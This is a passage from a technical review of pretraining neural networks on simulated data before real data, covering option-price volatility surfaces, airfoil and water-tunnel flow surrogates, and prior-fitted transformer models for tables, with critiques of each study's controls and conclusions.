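Rodriguez Manzi concludes that "synthetic pretraining transfers structural properties (smoothness, convexity) but not distributional ones", where the distributional properties are volatility levels and the shapes of smiles. The argument starts from the zero-shot failure, in which a network that had learned Heston's mix of volatilities misjudged the levels in a market with a different mix. But all three fine-tuned networks broke convexity less often than their from-scratch controls, including the two that had become less accurate. Since Heston surfaces are smooth and convex, the networks must have learned a tendency toward such surfaces in pretraining and kept it through fine-tuning.

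Pretraining improved accuracy only for the Transformer, which the thesis attributes to differences in architecture. The CNN and U-Net have a built-in tendency to treat nearby points as related, so 2,912 real surfaces were enough for them to learn the task without pretraining. The Transformer lacks this tendency and did worse when trained from scratch, so pretraining could help it more.

The calendar violations support this account, although the thesis gives them little weight. On simulated test surfaces, the pretrained networks had a calendar violation rate of 0.0%, so they had learned that rule. After fine-tuning on real data, all three broke it less often than their controls. The rates are low to begin with, but networks that retained the rule from pretraining should show this pattern.

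There is less evidence for the claim about levels. Most real volatilities fall inside the simulated range, and the network receives many of a surface's points as input, which largely reveal the level. Another possible cause of the zero-shot failure is the pattern of gaps. Real surfaces already lacked about 22.5% of their points on average, mostly at extreme strikes and short expiries, before the program hid any more. After it did, the networks had roughly 54% of the grid, against 70% in pretraining. When Rodriguez Manzi always hid the two most extreme strikes on *simulated* surfaces, in addition to the random 30%, the error rose by 47% for the CNN, 30% for the U-Net and just under 20% for the Transformer. Some of the zero-shot failure may therefore be due to the location of the gaps rather than any difference in volatility. Rescaling every surface to a common mean and spread would have directly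 tested the levels explanation.

### Did the networks inherit convexity?

Pretraining alone does not appear to have taught the networks convexity. Before fine-tuning on real data, the CNN broke convexity at 45.1% of points on the simulated test set, the U-Net at 44.9% and the Transformer at 45.0%, compared with only about 8.6% for the true surfaces. The networks' rates were no better than those of the networks trained from scratch on real data. The lower rates appeared only after fine-tuning.

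Rodriguez Manzi's explanation for the 8.6% violation rate, the coarse grid, can't be right, because any three points on a convex curve pass the convexity test, however far apart they are. One possible cause is numerical error. Options with extreme strikes and short expiries have very low prices, so a tiny error in the price can noticeably change the implied volatility. The other possible cause is that total variance in the Heston model isn't always convex. A formula for extreme strikes in *On refined volatility smile expansion in the Heston model* (2010) implies that total variance there contains a term that grows like a square root, which curves downwards. Heston prices are still free of arbitrage, so some of these "violations" may be legitimate.

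A violation rate of about 45% probably reflects fine jitter more than overall shape. Parts of a total variance curve are almost straight, and a tiny error there can change the test result. A network that reproduced a straight line with small random errors would fail at about half the points. The thesis counts every violation above a tolerance of 10⁻¹⁰, so one too small to matter to a trader counts as much as a large one. For the simulated data, Rodriguez Manzi therefore also reports "expected severity", the violation rate multiplied by the average size of a violation. The thesis doesn't report this measure for the comparison between fine-tuned and from-scratch networks on real data, where it would have been most useful.

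### The fine-tuning settings

Fine-tuning made the surfaces smoother, possibly because of the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each training step. The CNN and U-Net used a learning rate of 10⁻³ when trained from scratch and 10⁻⁵, a hundred times smaller, when fine-tuned. Large steps keep the weights bouncing around a good solution, which can leave jitter in the output, while small steps let them settle. The Transformer used 10⁻⁴ both times, with light dropout added (randomly switching off parts of the network during training). The violation rate fell by 10.5 percentage points for the CNN and 6.7 for the U-Net, but only 2.6 for the Transformer. This fits the idea that the smaller learning rate caused most of the improvement, though three networks are too few to establish it.

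Both explanations could be partly right. Pretraining may have given the networks a broadly convex shape hidden under jitter, and slow fine-tuning may then have removed the jitter. The thesis lacks the control needed to find out, a network trained from scratch on real data at a learning rate of 10⁻³ and then at 10⁻⁵. If that network's violations also fell to about a third of points, pretraining would explain little of the drop. The thesis also lacks a control pretrained on Heston surfaces with their convexity destroyed, which would help too.

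It also doesn't report how often the real surfaces violate convexity. Rodriguez Manzi used cubic splines (smooth joined curves) to move quotes onto the grid, and these can add ripples that weren't in the quotes. The fine-tuned CNN's violation rate would be close to that of the real surfaces if they broke convexity at, say, 30% of points, but all the networks' rates would be far off if the figure were 5%.

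The learning rate also makes the accuracy results harder to interpret. Training stopped once the validation error had gone 30 rounds without improving, or after 500 rounds at most. With steps a hundred times smaller, the CNN and U-Net may have stopped before they had fully adapted to the market. The formal definition of negative transfer assumes the same training procedure with and without the source data, but here the procedures differed. Errors were higher after fine-tuning, but the thesis can't show whether the Heston data or the fine-tuning procedure caused this.

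Some of the differences may also be due to chance. Rodriguez Manzi repeated the main simulated experiment with three random seeds but reports no repeats for the comparison on real data. On simulated data, the Transformer's RMSE had a standard deviation of 0.0004 between seeds, almost as large as its improvement of 0.0005 from pretraining. The U-Net's standard deviation was only 0.00004, but its original run had an RMSE of 0.0048, much further from the three-seed mean of 0.0045 than that would suggest, so three seeds evidently don't capture all the variation. The thesis lists several limitations, including the small number of seeds, the use of a single fund and a single simulator, and the choice to do very little tuning for each design.

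### Putting the rule into the loss

A more direct way to get convex surfaces is to penalise the network for breaking the rule. Rodriguez Manzi added a term to the loss, the quantity that training minimises:

loss = mean squared error + λ · average of max(0, −w″)²

The second term, weighted by λ, is zero where total variance is convex and elsewhere grows with the square of the downward curvature.

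On simulated data, a penalty with λ = 0.1 reduced violations with little effect on error. The CNN's violation rate fell from 45.1% to 31.8% and the Transformer's from 45.0% to 30.6%, while the CNN's error fell by about 4% and the Transformer's rose by about 4%. Violations also became much smaller, with the Transformer's expected severity falling by a factor of eight. The U-Net's error stayed flat at 0.0044 over three seeds, although it had seemed to improve by 6%. Raising λ to 1.0 lowered the Transformer's violation rate to 14% but raised its error by 30%, although these runs hadn't converged.

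These simulated results also bear on what networks inherit from their training data. Training on 8,000 almost entirely convex surfaces, with no other push toward convexity, left the networks about 45% convex. They became markedly more convex once the loss directly rewarded convexity.

On real data, Rodriguez Manzi used the penalty only while fine-tuning pretrained networks. Each cell gives RMSE and the convexity violation rate.

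| Network | From scratch | Pretrained and fine-tuned | Same, with penalty (λ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 0.0046, 43.9% | 0.0052, 33.4% | 0.0066, 24.2% |
| U-Net | 0.0046, 42.0% | 0.0054, 35.3% | 0.0074, 28.5% |
| Transformer | 0.0059, 44.9% | 0.0054, 42.3% | 0.0067, 21.6% |

The penalty raised the error by 24% to 37%. For the CNN and U-Net, it reduced accuracy by about two and a half times as much per percentage point of violations removed as the pretraining and fine-tuning step did. For the Transformer, pretraining barely changed the violation rate, while the penalty halved it. These comparisons aren't fair because the penalty was applied second, when the easier violations may already have been removed. A fair comparison would need networks trained from scratch on real data with the penalty, which the thesis doesn't include.

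Rodriguez Manzi suggests that the penalty hurts on real data because real surfaces have non-convex features, such as sharp bends at short expiries. The exact rule supports this explanation, because it allows total variance to curve downwards. The penalty therefore pushes the network away from some arbitrage-free shapes. A penalty on negative values of g would target the exact rule and might reduce accuracy less.

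### A simulator fitted to the market

Zhuang and Wu (2025) had more success with the same general approach in *Meta-Learning Neural Process for Implied Volatility Surfaces with SABR-induced Priors*. They trained their network on options on the S&P 500 index itself from 2006–2018 and tested it on 2019–2023. On each test day their network received 100 quotes and predicted all the others. Pretraining cut its RMSE from 165 to 96 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point of volatility).

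The main difference is the simulator. Zhuang and Wu used SABR, another textbook model, and refitted it to each training day's real quotes. Their simulated surfaces therefore started close to actual market levels, which mostly avoided the mismatch that Rodriguez Manzi blames for the zero-shot failure. But these surfaces are partly smoothed copies of the real data, which is a drawback for anyone interested in simulation itself.

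The gain was again in large errors, and overall MAE fell only slightly, from 49.0 to 48.2 basis points. Pretraining helped most where real examples were rare. MAE fell from 79.1 to 53.3 for options with more than a year to run, which made up under 5% of the training quotes, but rose from 43.7 to 50.4 for those with less than three months to run, which made up 75%.

Zhuang and Wu also checked the exact butterfly condition, which tests for inherited structure better than a count of non-convex points does, but they show the result only for 9 March 2020, during the COVID crash. The smiles from the pretrained network passed, while those from the network trained only on market data had large violations. However, the fine-tuning learning rate was 25 times smaller than the one for the market-only network, so, as in the thesis, the lower learning rate could also explain the smoother surfaces.

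Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Economics to the Machines*, also pretrained a network on data from an economic model and fine-tuned it on real option data. The network beat both the economic model and purely data-driven models, with especially large gains when data were scarce, markets were unstable or the economic model was roughly right. Rodriguez Manzi's CNN and U-Net were trained under nearly the opposite conditions, with thousands of real surfaces and a simulator not fitted to them. The thesis didn't repeat the comparison with fewer real surfaces, so it doesn't show whether Heston pretraining would have helped with only a few hundred.

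## Fluid flow: from solver to solver and from solver to experiment

The Heston model differs from the options market in several ways, so Rodriguez Manzi could only guess which difference caused the harm. Research on fluid flow can get closer to an answer because an engineer can change one part of a simulation and keep the rest fixed.

### What a flow surrogate does

Engineers calculate how air moves around a wing with a solver, a program that divides the space around the wing into small cells and searches for velocities and pressures that satisfy the equations of fluid motion. Every new shape, speed or angle needs a new run, and each run takes a lot of computation. A neural surrogate is a network trained on the solver's past results. Given a shape and the flow conditions, it predicts what the solver would have computed, using a fraction of the computation. Other surrogates take a few frames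 of a flow and predict the next ones.

The surrogate needs thousands of solver runs as training data, and it needs new runs whenever the shapes or the physics change. Pretraining is meant to reduce the number of new runs.

### A second solver in place of reality

Pochinapeddi and colleagues tested this with simulated data for both the source and the target. The source data were 254,909 solver results for conventional airfoils (wing cross-sections). The solver approximates turbulence with the standard Spalart–Allmaras model, set up here to treat the thin layer of air next to the wing as turbulent from almost the front edge.

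The first of the two targets used the same solver settings on a new family of airfoils, shaped to keep that thin layer smooth for as long as possible. The second used the same new family but added a transition model, which calculates where the smooth layer turns turbulent. All three datasets covered air speeds from 0.10 to 0.85 times the speed of sound and wing angles from −2° to 6°. The network was therefore never tested on speeds or angles outside the range it was trained on, which is the only kind of shift that many earlier tests included.

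The first target is close to a pure covariate shift, because the inputs change but the solver's rules don't. The second adds a concept shift, since the same airfoil in the same wind now has a different correct answer. The collection has no conventional airfoils computed with the transition model, so the study can't isolate the effect of the concept shift.

The network, a U-Net with 22 million weights, predicts velocity and pressure at every point of a grid around the airfoil. Adding up the pressure over the surface gives the lift. The table shows the average error in the lift coefficient, a standard unitless measure of lift.

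| | New shapes | New shapes and transition model |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot error | 0.495 | 0.330 |
| Error from scratch, 1,000 samples | 0.0529 | 0.0571 |
| Error fine-tuned, 1,000 samples | 0.0377 | 0.0457 |
| Sample-efficiency gain at 1,000 | 3.25 | 2.58 |
| Sample-efficiency gain at 5,000 | 1.56 | 1.86 |
| Sample-efficiency gain at 10,000 | 1.37 | 1.70 |
| Error from scratch, all data | 0.0266 | 0.0300 |
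| Error fine-tuned, all data | 0.0262 | 0.0287 |

The zero-shot errors are 0.88 and 0.94 times the average size of the lift, so the pretrained network did little better than predicting zero lift for every airfoil, which would score 1. Its error on conventional airfoils not used in training was only 0.0266. The predictions failed on the new family of shapes even though the physics was unchanged. The grid may be partly responsible, because the number of points around the airfoil also rose from 292 to 304.

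The predicted flows looked much better than one would expect from the lift figures. On one typical airfoil from the second target, the zero-shot network got the broad pattern of every quantity right but misplaced details above the wing and in the wake behind it. Lift depends on the pressure difference between the upper and lower surfaces, so errors above the wing affect it strongly. Fine-tuning on 1,000 samples cut the lift error for this airfoil from 0.242 to 0.020, compared with 0.031 for the from-scratch control.

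### Why the gains shrink and change places

With 1,000 target samples, pretraining helped more on the first target, where the physics was unchanged, but with 5,000 it helped more on the second. Pochinapeddi and colleagues conclude that a mismatch in the physics doesn't reduce the benefit of pretraining by a fixed amount. The first target is also easier for the control, which needs less data to catch up there. With all 36,412 training samples of the first target, the control's error was within 0.0004 of the pretrained network's. On the second target, a gap of 0.0013 remained with all the training data, although each of these full-data figures comes from a single run.

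The comparison is fairer than the one on option prices. Both networks used the same learning rate, and the control, which converged more slowly, trained for 300 passes through the data against the fine-tuned network's 150. The main results also favour the control by using the best of its three random starts, which gave an error of 0.0537 on the first target, while the worst gave 0.0676. The fine-tuned network's error ranged only from 0.0360 to 0.0394. However, every fine-tuned network began from the same pretraining run, so this range does not include variation between pretraining runs.

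The gains are too uncertain to justify two decimal places. Pochinapeddi and colleagues trained the control on 1,000 and 5,000 samples but on no size in between, and the gain of 3.25 is interpolated between those points. Two other reasonable ways of drawing the curve give gains of 2.8 and 4.8 for the first target, and 2.2 and 3.6 for the second. The first target has the larger gain each time, but its lead isn't secure, because the 95% interval for the difference between the two gains in a repeat of the study runs from 0.03 to 1.25.

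Lift also benefited least from pretraining. For pressure on the airfoil surface, the gains at 1,000 samples were 5.3 and 3.7.

### What the pretrained network supplied

To find out what carried over, Pochinapeddi and colleagues froze most of the network and trained only parts of it on 1,000 samples. They then did the same with a network whose frozen weights were random. The errors below are for the first target and come from a single draw of training samples.

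| What they trained | Pretrained weights | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation layers and last layer (0.05% of weights) | 0.0566 | 0.5526 |
| Added adapter (5% extra weights) | 0.0412 | 0.1117 |
| Everything | 0.0387 | 0.0537 |

The adapter on frozen pretrained weights achieved 83% of the improvement that full fine-tuning made over training from scratch. The same adapter on random weights did much worse than training from scratch, so the pretrained network must already have computed useful features of the flow, which the adapter only had to recombine. The share was about 93% for the second target, but only 60% when the 1,000 samples were spread over as many airfoils as possible.

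The top row shows the result of training only the normalisation layers and the last layer. Normalisation layers rescale the signals inside a network, so this mostly changes how strongly existing features count. Pochinapeddi and colleagues point out that it did no better than training from scratch, and conclude that the shift wasn't just a matter of scale. But it reduced the error from 0.495 to 0.0566, which is about 96% of the distance from the zero-shot error to the fully fine-tuned one. The figure for the second target is also about 96%. Rescaling features that the network already had could therefore correct most of the zero-shot error, much as the structure hypothesis predicts. The last few per cent of the improvement required new combinations of features, and pretraining gained its lead over the control in that part.

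The normalisation layers sit throughout the network, so rescaling them can switch features on and off as well as shift the output up or down, which means structure and levels aren't cleanly separated.

### More shapes or more conditions

An engineer limited to 1,000 solver runs has to decide how to divide them among airfoils. For their main results, Pochinapeddi and colleagues used about 13 combinations of speed and angle per airfoil, so 1,000 runs would cover roughly 80 airfoils. They also tried spreading the 1,000 runs over 851 airfoils, with about one combination each.

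This lowered the fine-tuned network's error from 0.0377 to 0.0342 on the first target and from 0.0457 to 0.0416 on the second. The control also improved, so the gain from pretraining could have stayed the same. It rose from 3.3 to 4.0 on the first target, with no overlap between repeats, but only from 2.6 to 2.7 on the second, which is well within the variation between repeats.

They suggest that pretraining had already covered the full range of speeds and angles, so the model only had to learn the new shapes from the target data. The second target also involved transition physics, which the model could not have learned from any source data.

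Extra conditions still help once there are plenty of shapes. A set of 10,000 runs on 777 airfoils gave errors of 0.0290 and 0.0322, 15% and 23% lower than those from the 1,000 runs on 851 airfoils.

### Water tunnels and a burner

In the airfoil study, a solver produced all the targets, so they contained no measurement noise and no physics missing from the solver. RealPDEBench, the benchmark by Hu and colleagues, includes real measurements. It contains 736 real and simulated recordings of five systems, and most recordings have more than 2,000 frames. Four of the systems are in water tunnels: a fixed cylinder, a cylinder moved back and forth by a motor, a cylinder that vibrates in the current, and a foil (a wing shape under water). The fifth is a burner running on ammonia, methane and air.

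The researchers added glass beads a hundredth of a millimetre wide to the water tunnels and lit a thin slice of the water with a laser. High-speed cameras filmed the beads, and software calculated the water's velocity from their movement. At the burner, a camera recorded the flame's light. The researchers then simulated every system at the same settings as the experiments.

The benchmark has ten baselines. Nine are neural network designs, one of which comes in two sizes, and the tenth is a traditional method that needs no training. Hu and colleagues trained each network in three ways: on all the simulated data, on the real training data, and on the simulated data followed by the real training data. They always tested on real recordings at settings absent from the real training data.

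However, the simulated data included those settings. Each experiment has a matching simulation, and Hu and colleagues pretrained on all the simulations, including those that match the test recordings. This is legitimate, because an engineer can also simulate the conditions that matter before measuring them. But it makes the test easier for the pretrained networks than a test on conditions that nobody had simulated.

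### Simulated against real training

Training on real data always lowered the relative error, by the 9% to 79% mentioned earlier, so every network showed negative zero-shot transfer on this measure. The burner was the hardest case. Networks trained on simulated data mostly had relative errors between 0.7 and 0.9, and one scored 1.10, which is worse than predicting a completely dark flame. Even the networks trained on real data mostly had errors above 0.5.

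By RMSE, however, two networks did better on the fixed cylinder after simulated training than after real training. The GK-Transformer had an RMSE of 0.0876 against 0.1196, and the smaller version of DPOT had 0.0513 against 0.0586. Their relative errors were still much worse after simulated training (0.294 against 0.090, and 0.147 against 0.098). The two measures can disagree because RMSE gives most weight to fast flows with large absolute errors, while relative error measures the error against the size of the flow. Whether simulation could replace measurement for these two networks therefore depends on which flows matter to the user.

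Hu and colleagues also compared how strongly each frequency appeared in the predicted and real flows. This matters because water passing a cylinder forms swirls on alternate sides in a regular rhythm. On the motor-driven cylinder, networks trained on simulations had much larger frequency errors than networks trained on measurements. The structure hypothesis predicts that exact levels, such as this rhythm, will be lost in transfer.

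### Added noise and hidden pressure

Hu and colleagues changed the simulated data in two ways so that they would better resemble the measurements. The first was to add random noise, because real velocity data are noisy, unlike the smooth solver output.

The second deals with quantities missing from the real measurements. The water-tunnel simulations contain pressure and two components of velocity, but the cameras captured only the velocities. The training program therefore hid the pressure at random in some of the simulated examples, so that the network had to learn to work with or without it. Discarding the simulated pressure entirely would have wasted information about how the flow develops, but a network that always received it in pretraining might have depended on it and then failed on real data.

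*Sim+Real* (Rautela, Scheinker and colleagues, 2026), which reused the benchmark's settings, lists the probability of hiding the pressure as 0.5 for the vibrating cylinder and 0.1 for the other three water-tunnel systems. In those three, the network would have had the pressure in about nine out of ten pretraining examples but in none of the real ones. This difference alone may account for some of the zero-shot failure, much as the pattern of gaps may have contributed to the failure on option prices.

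The simulated and real data differ most for the burner. According to RealPDEBench's *Dataset Download* page, the simulation models 38 chemical species and 184 reactions and takes up about 110 gigabytes, while the real recordings of the flame's light take up about 0.2 gigabytes.

Simulators are sometimes used because they provide quantities that experiments don't measure. In *Graph Neural ODE Digital Twins for Control-Oriented Reactor Thermal-Hydraulic Forecasting*, Almukhametov, Lim and colleagues (2026) wanted to predict temperatures at points in a reactor test facility that have no sensors. They pretrained a network on solver output, where every temperature is known, and fine-tuned it on only 30 measured sequences. The network learned that heat transfer grows as a power of the flow rate, with an exponent that agrees with established formulas. This relationship is a structural property in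 the sense used here, but the solver may have been built on similar formulas, in which case the network only recovered a relationship that was already in the solver.

### Is the improvement consistent?

Hu and colleagues write in their abstract that pretraining on simulated data "consistently improves both accuracy and convergence", but on the project's website they say that it "often outperforms" training on real data alone. The full results support the website's more cautious claim. In at least nine of the 50 comparisons (ten networks on five systems), the RMSE was higher after pretraining and fine-tuning than after training on real data alone.

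| System | Network | Real data only | Simulated, then real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cylinder | MWT | 0.0540 | 0.0584 |
| Fixed cylinder | DPOT, large | 0.0390 | 0.0394 |
| Motor-driven cylinder | DPOT, small | 0.0084 | 0.0085 |
| Motor-driven cylinder | DPOT, large | 0.0084 | 0.0085 |
| Foil | DeepONet | 0.0222 | 0.0226 |
| Foil | DPOT, small | 0.0106 | 0.0109 |
| Foil | DPOT, large | 0.0105 | 0.0109 |
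| Burner | GK-Transformer | 0.0247 | 0.0258 |
| Burner | DPOT, small | 0.0209 | 0.0211 |

Six of the nine involve DPOT, which its developers had already pretrained on a large collection of simulated flows and other physical systems before Hu and colleagues downloaded it. The "real data only" version of DPOT is therefore not a from-scratch control. These six results show that a second round of simulated pretraining, on a simulator matched to the experiment, often adds nothing to a first round on general physics. They don't show that simulation was useless, and DPOT was one of the most accurate networks in the benchmark.

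The other three cases are negative transfer in the strict sense. Each involves a different design and a different system, and none of these designs had a higher RMSE after pretraining on any other system. RMSE rose by 8% for MWT, 2% for DeepONet and 4% for the GK-Transformer. Relative error also rose in all three cases, so the result doesn't depend on the measure. But the table reports no spread between runs. In the airfoil study, changing only the random starting weights moved the control's error by up to 26%, so chance could easily explain increases of 2% to 8%.

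The same doubt applies to many of the improvements. For the U-Net, pretraining lowered the RMSE by 10% on the fixed cylinder and 6% on the foil, but by only about 1% on the other three systems. The networks that improved most had done badly when trained on real data alone. WDNO, a network that generates flows by gradually removing noise, lowered its RMSE on the foil by 35% with pretraining, from 0.0162 to 0.0106, but the U-Net had reached 0.0100 without it. By relative error there are more exceptions, at least a dozen, including the U-Net on the fixed cylinder.

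The claim that pretraining speeds up training has better support. On the four water-tunnel systems, the pretrained networks reached the controls' best error in, on average, 50% to 65% as many updates as the controls. The pretrained DeepONet on the foil needed only 52% as many updates but ended with a higher test error than its control.

### One after the other, or both at once

Rautela and colleagues compared fine-tuning with co-training, which they call joint training, on the four water-tunnel systems. They used MORPH, a network that accepts different sets of physical quantities, so it could take both simulated flows with pressure and measured flows without it. They trained two versions from random initial values, one with 17.5 million weights and one with 48.2 million.

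Sequential training used 10,000 updates on simulated data followed by 10,000 on real data. Joint training used 10,000 updates, each on a batch of simulated data and a batch of real data, weighted equally. Both networks therefore processed the same number of examples from each source. Two other networks each had 10,000 updates on only one source. The table shows the RMSE on real test data, with the smaller network first in each cell.

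| System | Real data only | Sequential | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cylinder | 0.0935, 0.0911 | 0.0955, 0.0925 | 0.0807, 0.0786 |
| Motor-driven cylinder | 0.0236, 0.0193 | 0.0183, 0.0150 | 0.0276, 0.0203 |
| Vibrating cylinder | 0.0217, 0.0213 | 0.0197, 0.0180 | 0.0273, 0.0255 |
| Foil | 0.0225, 0.0481 | 0.0187, 0.0242 | 0.0235, 0.0250 |

Sequential training was best in six of the eight cases, and joint training was best in the two with the fixed cylinder. Joint training did worse on the real system than training on real data alone in five of the eight cases. A smaller weight for the simulated data might have done better, but Rautela and colleagues trained only with equal weights.

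The fixed cylinder is again the exception. Sequential training there gave an RMSE about 2% higher than training on real data alone, which is negative transfer, but a lower relative error. Joint training had the lowest RMSE and the highest relative error of the three methods.

All of these figures come from one random seed. The larger network trained on real foil data had more than twice the error of the smaller one (0.0481 against 0.0225). Its training run seems to have gone wrong, so the apparent halving of its error through pretraining is not very reliable. Even the networks trained only on real data used some information from the simulations, because Rautela and colleagues rescaled all inputs using the mean and spread of the simulated data.

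### What fine-tuning makes the network forget

Rautela and colleagues also tested every network on simulated flows. After fine-tuning on real data, the sequential networks had 2.5 to 7 times the RMSE of networks trained only on simulations. For the smaller network on the fixed cylinder, RMSE was 0.105 after fine-tuning and 0.015 with simulations only. A network trained without simulations had an RMSE of 0.109, so fine-tuning removed almost all of pretraining's benefit on simulated flows. In the other cases, the sequential network kept at most 23% of the advantage that pretraining had given it over a network trained without simulations, and on the motor-driven cylinder it did worse than that network.

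A short calculation shows how this can happen. Let R_s be the error on simulated data and R_e the error on experimental data. Let g_s and g_e be their gradients, the directions of change in the weights that would increase each error fastest. Fine-tuning moves the weights by a small step η against g_e alone. To a first approximation, the simulated error then changes by

ΔR_s ≈ −η · (g_s · g_e)

If the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions, their product is negative and the simulated error rises. Joint training moves against the average of the two gradients, which gives

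ΔR_s ≈ −(η/2) · (‖g_s‖² + g_s · g_e)

The term ‖g_s‖² is never negative, so it always acts to reduce the simulated error, but a strong enough conflict between the gradients can outweigh it. The same reasoning explains why joint training tends to fit the real data less closely, since the simulated gradient can pull the weights away from the best fit. Rautela and colleagues didn't measure the gradients during training, so the calculation describes only a possible cause.

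Joint training largely prevented the forgetting, with RMSEs on simulated flows 60% to 87% lower than after sequential training. When Rautela and colleagues averaged performance over real and simulated tests, joint training came first in every case. This is partly because the score measures what joint training optimises. But joint training still came first in every case when the simulated test counted for only 20% of the score.

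Pretraining lowered the error on six of the eight real tests, even though the network became worse at imitating the simulator after fine-tuning. Something useful must have survived that accuracy on simulated flows doesn't measure. It could be structure shared by both kinds of flow, or simply a better set of starting weights. If fine-tuning improves predictions of the real flow, forgetting the simulated flows may not matter, and could even be a sign that the network has discarded the simulator's mistakes.

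The loss is more serious for pressure. The real data contain no pressure measurements, so nothing in fine-tuning keeps the network's pressure predictions accurate. After sequential training, the relative error of predicted pressure on simulated flows was between 0.61 and 0.98, where 1 is the error from predicting zero everywhere. After joint training, it was between 0.11 and 0.45. An engineer who wants a network to predict pressure in a real water tunnel therefore has a reason to train on simulated and real data together, even if the velocity predictions become somewhat less accurate. The accuracy of the pressure predictions in a real tunnel remains untested.

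## Tables: models trained only on invented datasets

The option-price and fluid-flow networks mostly did badly on real data until they had trained on some. Models for tables are the clearest exception. Developers can train them entirely on program-generated tables, and other people then use them on patient records, loan applications or sensor logs without changing any weights. On standard benchmarks, the best of these models now beat methods tuned separately for each table.

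The task is to predict one column of a table from the others, such as whether someone will repay a loan, given their age, income and debts. The answer is known for some rows and has to be predicted for the rest. For about two decades the strongest method was gradient-boosted decision trees. Each tree is a small set of yes-or-no rules, and a long series of trees is built in order, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. An engineer has to train and tune them again for every table.

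### How a prior-fitted network works

A prior-fitted network (PFN) is a transformer that takes a whole table as input, with answers for some rows, and predicts the missing answers in one pass. TabPFN, the first well-known PFN for tables, handled up to 1,000 rows. Researchers have since used the same method for time series.

Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *TabICLv2*, published the full recipe for one of these models. It repeats the following steps:

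1. The program draws the size of the table and a random causal graph, a set of points joined by arrows that run from causes to effects and never form a loop.
2. It gives each point a random function of its causes. There are eight kinds, including small neural networks, groups of decision trees and plain linear functions.
3. For every row, it draws random numbers at the points without causes and follows the arrows to calculate all the others.
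4. It reads the columns, including the one to predict, from randomly chosen points. Much of the graph stays hidden, so the visible columns rarely determine the answer completely.
5. The transformer receives the table with some of the answers removed and predicts them. Training then adjusts the weights to make the true answers more probable.

The program discards tables on which a simple tree model can't beat a constant guess. This filter and a check on the graph together remove about 35% of the tables where the target is a category and 25% of those where it is a number. TabICLv2 trained on about 35 million tables, and the earlier TabPFN v2 on about 130 million.

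To use the trained network on a real table, the user gives it the rows with known answers and the new rows together. The network's weights stay fixed, so it learns about the table only from this input. Researchers call this in-context learning.

### Why the loss leads to a Bayesian prediction

Let D be the answered rows, x a new row, y its true answer and q_θ(y | x, D) the probability that a network with weights θ gives to that answer. Training minimises

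L(θ) = E[ −log q_θ(y | x, D) ]

where E is the average over all the tables that the generator can produce.

Now hold D and x fixed. Many causal models could have produced these rows, and they disagree about y, so the generator only implies a probability p(y | x, D) for each possible answer. The average loss for this input is

−Σ_y p(y | x, D) · log q_θ(y | x, D) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q_θ)

H(p), the entropy, is the uncertainty that even a perfect predictor would have, and the weights can't change it. KL is a measure of how far q_θ is from p. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are equal. The loss is therefore lowest when the network outputs exactly p(y | x, D) for every input. If φ stands for a causal model, this probability is

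p(y | x, D) = Σ_φ p(y | x, φ) · p(φ | x, D)

with an integral in place of the sum if there are infinitely many models. This is the Bayesian prediction. It averages the predictions of all the causal models, giving each a weight that depends on how often the generator draws it (the prior) and how well it explains the rows.

A trained network only approximates this minimum. *From Synthetic Priors to Model Behavior* (Zhao, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which the predictions of several such models, unlike exact Bayesian predictions, were not consistent with any single joint distribution.

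### What the real rows supply

Suppose a generator makes only two kinds of table, equally often. In the first kind, a certain yes-or-no column matches the answer 90% of the time, and in the second it matches 50% of the time, so it is useless. A real table has four rows with known answers, and the column matches in three of them. The first kind produces such rows with probability 0.9³ × 0.1 = 0.073 and the second with probability 0.5⁴ = 0.063, so the Bayesian prediction is a 72% chance of a match in the next row.

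If the generator made the useless kind nine times as often, the prediction would be only 55%. But with 36 matches in 40 answered rows, both generators give a prediction of 90%. Wrong frequencies in the generator matter when the real table is small, but real rows soon outweigh them.

However, the model can use the rows only to choose among possibilities that the generator produces. Suppose the generator produces only columns that match 50% or 90% of the time, but the real column matches 75% of the time. After 400 rows, the model will predict 90%, because 90% fits the rows better than 50% does. More rows would only increase its confidence in the wrong answer. Actual generators reduce this danger by drawing from a vast range of causal models.

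The real rows also supply levels and scales. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (Qu, Hudovernik and colleagues, 2026) rescales each column, and any number to be predicted, using the mean and spread of the answered rows. In *TabPFN-3.5* (Prior Labs, 2026), the network also receives each value's rank among the answered rows of its column. Incomes and their logarithms have the same ranks, so the heavy tail of the incomes doesn't affect this part of the input.

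The airfoil network of Pochinapeddi and colleagues received a wing shape and the flow conditions but no solved examples from the new family of wings, so the right answers had to be in its weights already. A PFN's weights need only contain a method for drawing conclusions from rows, and that method may be fairly simple. A mechanistic study that *TabAbax* (2026) cites found that table models with different designs all predict by a kind of similarity comparison between rows.

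These zero-shot models receive labelled target data, so benchmarks compare them with tree-based models and neural networks trained on the same rows. Well-tuned tree-based models are probably much harder to beat than a control trained from scratch, because a large transformer that starts from random weights would probably overfit one small table. But a win in these comparisons shows the value of the whole system, not of the invented tables alone.

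### TabPFN v2 and continued training on real tables

In *Real-TabPFN*, Garg, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested TabPFN v2 on 29 real datasets with up to 10,000 rows. They measured ROC AUC, the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, and rescaled it on each dataset so that the best method got 1 and the worst 0. TabPFN v2 averaged 0.954 without tuning, higher than every conventional method after four hours of tuning each. Well-tuned trees still did better on many of the datasets.

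They then continued its training on 71 real tables from two public collections, and the average rose to 0.976. This differs from fine-tuning in the usual sense, because none of the 71 tables was a target. All of them had more than 10,000 rows, which no test dataset did, and the researchers also compared column names and individual rows to rule out overlap. To keep the network from forgetting its original training, they used a tiny learning rate and added a penalty to the loss,

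(α/2) · ‖w − w⁰‖²

which grows as the weights w move away from their starting values w⁰.

Training on about 97,000 small real tables from the web, with roughly 100 rows each, made the network worse. The gain from the 71 large tables grew as the network received more rows of each, from 2,048 (as in its original training) up to 20,000. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the tables' length rather than from their being real. Longer invented tables can also help a great deal. When Qu, Hudovernik and colleagues moved from invented tables of 1,024 rows to ones of up to 10,240, their models gained 65 to 170 points on the Elo scale, a rating based on pairwise wins. They changed other parts of the generator at the same stage, so length may account for only part of the gain. The right control for Real-TabPFN would be continued training on invented tables as long as the 71 real ones.

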